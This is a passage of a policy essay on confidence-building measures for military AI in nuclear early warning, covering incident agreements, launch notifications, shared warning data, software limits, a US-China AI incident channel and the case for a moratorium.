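Under confidence-building measures, governments usually share information, admit observers, follow rules for military operations or limit how ready their forces are. Most proposals for AI involve sharing information or following rules, because inspecting software would reveal a great deal to observers.

| Measure | What each side reveals | How the other side could see compliance | Why a state unsure of its retaliatory force might refuse |
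|---|---|---|---|
| Training against automation bias | Nothing at present | Only from published training results | It has little reason to |
| Incidents agreement for autonomous systems | Where such systems operate, and when one malfunctions | By watching how they behave | Admitting a malfunction exposes a weakness |
| Launch notification | The time and place of a planned launch | With its own satellites and radars | It has little reason to, except for secret tests |
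| Shared warning data | What its sensors detect and, indirectly, what they miss | By comparing the data with its own | A rival could learn where it is blind |
| Limits on AI in warning | How its warning software works | Only by inspecting software that could change the next day | It may want the minutes that automation saves |
| AI-incident channel | That its AI has caused or suffered an incident | By whether messages arrive and prove accurate | Reporting a fault could invite an attack |

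The Political Declaration on military AI is the existing text closest to the subject. Its training provision is partly meant to reduce automation bias, but the declaration is not legally binding, and the provision requires so little that almost any state could accept it. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration but appears to pay it little attention. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) finds that none of the main initiatives on military AI adequately addresses the nuclear dangers. A stronger training provision might have governments publish how often their crews accept staged false alarms and reject staged attacks, though a government with poor results would have reason to keep them secret.

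In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The 1972 agreement required American and Soviet warships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The two navies also exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss incidents. Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". An equivalent for AI would encourage governments to notify each other about autonomous systems in the field and accidents involving them. This would affect nuclear warning indirectly. For instance, if an uncrewed submarine strayed towards a missile submarine's base, a prompt notice might stop the other side from treating it as preparation for an attack.

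Nobody can see how much of a drone's behaviour comes from software, whereas a captain in 1972 could see whether a gun was pointing at his ship. Horowitz acknowledges this and expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Proving that a software failure was an accident is also hard. A government that had sent the submarine deliberately would send the same message as one that had lost control of it, so the message alone is almost no evidence either way. Recalling similar vehicles would be better evidence, because a government planning an attack would not want to withdraw them.

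### Launch notices and shared warning data

Advance notice of a launch changes how an officer should interpret an alarm. A 1988 agreement commits the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch and impact areas. Each side can check these notices with its existing sensors. But a notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens, and Norway's did not in 1995. Warning software could match each detection to a list of announced launches. It would need safeguards, because an attacker could announce a harmless test as cover, and the software should not dismiss ten other missiles because it expected one.

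Sharing warning data would help with unannounced launches. In 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a joint data exchange centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side and exchange processed data on launches their countries' systems had detected. The centre never opened. The two governments argued over taxes and legal liability, and then relations deteriorated. However, a temporary centre in Colorado brought Russian and American officers together around New Year 2000, when both governments worried that computers would mishandle the date, so the idea was workable for at least a few weeks.

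A rival's data are most believable when the alarm concerns a third country's launch. If a centre for sharing early-warning data had existed in 1995, American data could have helped Russia identify the Norwegian rocket. But a rival planning a surprise attack would supply data showing no launch, just as it would if it had really launched nothing. Years of accurate reports would not entirely solve this problem, because an attacker could build up a good record and then exploit it. Countries should therefore use shared data only in addition to their own sensors.

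AI gives rival governments a new reason to share records of space launches, test firings and false alarms, which could be used to test warning software. Horowitz worries that openness about military AI may help a rival make its systems more effective. That objection seems weaker for early warning than for most military uses, given Schelling's argument that each side can gain from the other's better warning. But it applies in full if the same software could also track the other side's mobile launchers.

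Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would resemble permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. A government could share such a safety technique without making the other side's weapons more powerful. He admits it is technically unclear how this would work for AI. Methods for testing whether a warning model is overconfident might be one example, and governments could share them without sharing the model or its data.

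### Limits on what the software may do

Rivals could also agree to bar AI from certain tasks. Horowitz's version of such an agreement would allow pattern recognition in early warning and require a person in the loop only for launching weapons. Like the US-Chinese statement, it would not cover the warning itself. A limit on warning systems might bar software from dismissing a possible missile launch unless an officer can review the dismissal, but other countries could not tell from outside whether a warning centre complied.

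War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives further reasons to expect little from formal arms control. AI has both civilian and military uses, cheating would be hard to detect, and uncertainty about future advantages makes governments reluctant to accept restrictions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

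States that fear a first strike may want automatic retaliation and so refuse any limits on software. Strong states can share this concern. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued for an American version of the Soviet "dead hand" retaliation system. To reassure states that fear a first strike, rivals might have to combine any limit on software with restraint in tracking those states' submarines and mobile missiles.

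Rival governments may find it easier to agree on limits to what AI does to each other's warning systems. The Straits Times reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on a rival's nuclear command systems, and that Jiang would prohibit autonomous attacks on them. The victim would have a chance of detecting an intrusion, though it might struggle to tell whether a person had ordered it. A state with vulnerable forces also has a clear interest in these limits, because they protect the system that would warn of an attack and carry an order to retaliate.

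### The American-Chinese incident channel

American officials proposed an incident-notification mechanism to China before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Both governments still announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called these "SI" incidents, for "super intelligence", while China called them "AI" incidents (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

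In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also expected them to share practices for testing advanced models before release. But on 17 November, the day before an Asia-Pacific summit where Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements what counted as an incident, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

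Those details would determine whether the channel could help during a false alarm. A message that goes through a finance ministry, or waits for officials to agree that a satellite error is an "AI incident", would arrive too late for a president with only minutes to decide. Jiang's proposed dedicated military hotline would suit a false alarm better. Even with a hotline, neither side would be eager to report that its warning software was failing, since the other would then know when an attack might go unnoticed.

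The channel might be more useful for slower incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran in 2026. A government with hours to check a claim could gain a lot by asking the other side about it.

Cold War precedents give modest grounds for hope. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to establish permanent risk reduction centres, whose role they extended to cyber incidents in 2013. Arrangements that start small can therefore grow, although they can also lapse. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document,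 a European confidence-building agreement. The American-Chinese channel has no verification or enforcement, so its value will depend on whether officials get used to exchanging accurate messages about minor incidents before a major one occurs.

### Should governments wait?

A moratorium would keep machine learning out of operational nuclear warning until governments had met agreed conditions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has called for a similar measure for military AI in general, urging Congress to write at least five safeguards into law before deployment goes further.

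The main argument for waiting is that nobody can test the software against a real attack, and a mistake could be irreversible. A warning system is also hard to remove once staff and procedures depend on it. Agahi cites a conventional strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as an example of what can happen when militaries don't adequately verify the intelligence behind AI-generated assessments. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The case supports stricter checking of AI-assisted targeting, but it is only indirect evidence about missile warning.

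Opponents can reply that the existing systems are dangerous too, and that software able to recognise the errors behind the Cold War alarms would be worth having soon. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a similar case for giving AI support to the president, who might have only a few minutes to choose among nuclear options. That support might be worse than hours with human advisers, but the president may not have hours. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also finds opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance, where errors would usually be easier to correct.

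Whether a government should delay fielding a new system depends largely on how long the system stays dangerous and whether waiting makes it safer. Suppose a mature system would lower the annual risk of accidental launch by 0.2 percentage points, but an immature one would raise it by 0.5 points in each of its first two years. A government that fielded the system now would add 1 point of risk in those two years and remove 0.6 points over the next three, so its total risk would be higher than if it had waited all five years. If the immature system added only 0.2 points a year, fielding it now would be slightly better. If the dangerous period starts only when officers begin to rely on the system, a moratorium merely postpones it.

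Parallel running avoids part of this dilemma, because engineers can find faults while the old system keeps its authority. A moratorium could therefore bar machine learning only from raising or dismissing an alarm by itself, which would sacrifice less than a moratorium on all use. It could still permit software that checks whether a sensor is working. Even this narrower moratorium would most burden states with poor sensors and vulnerable missiles. They have the most to gain from better warning but the least time to catch its mistakes, and a rival could not prove to them that it was observing the moratorium too.
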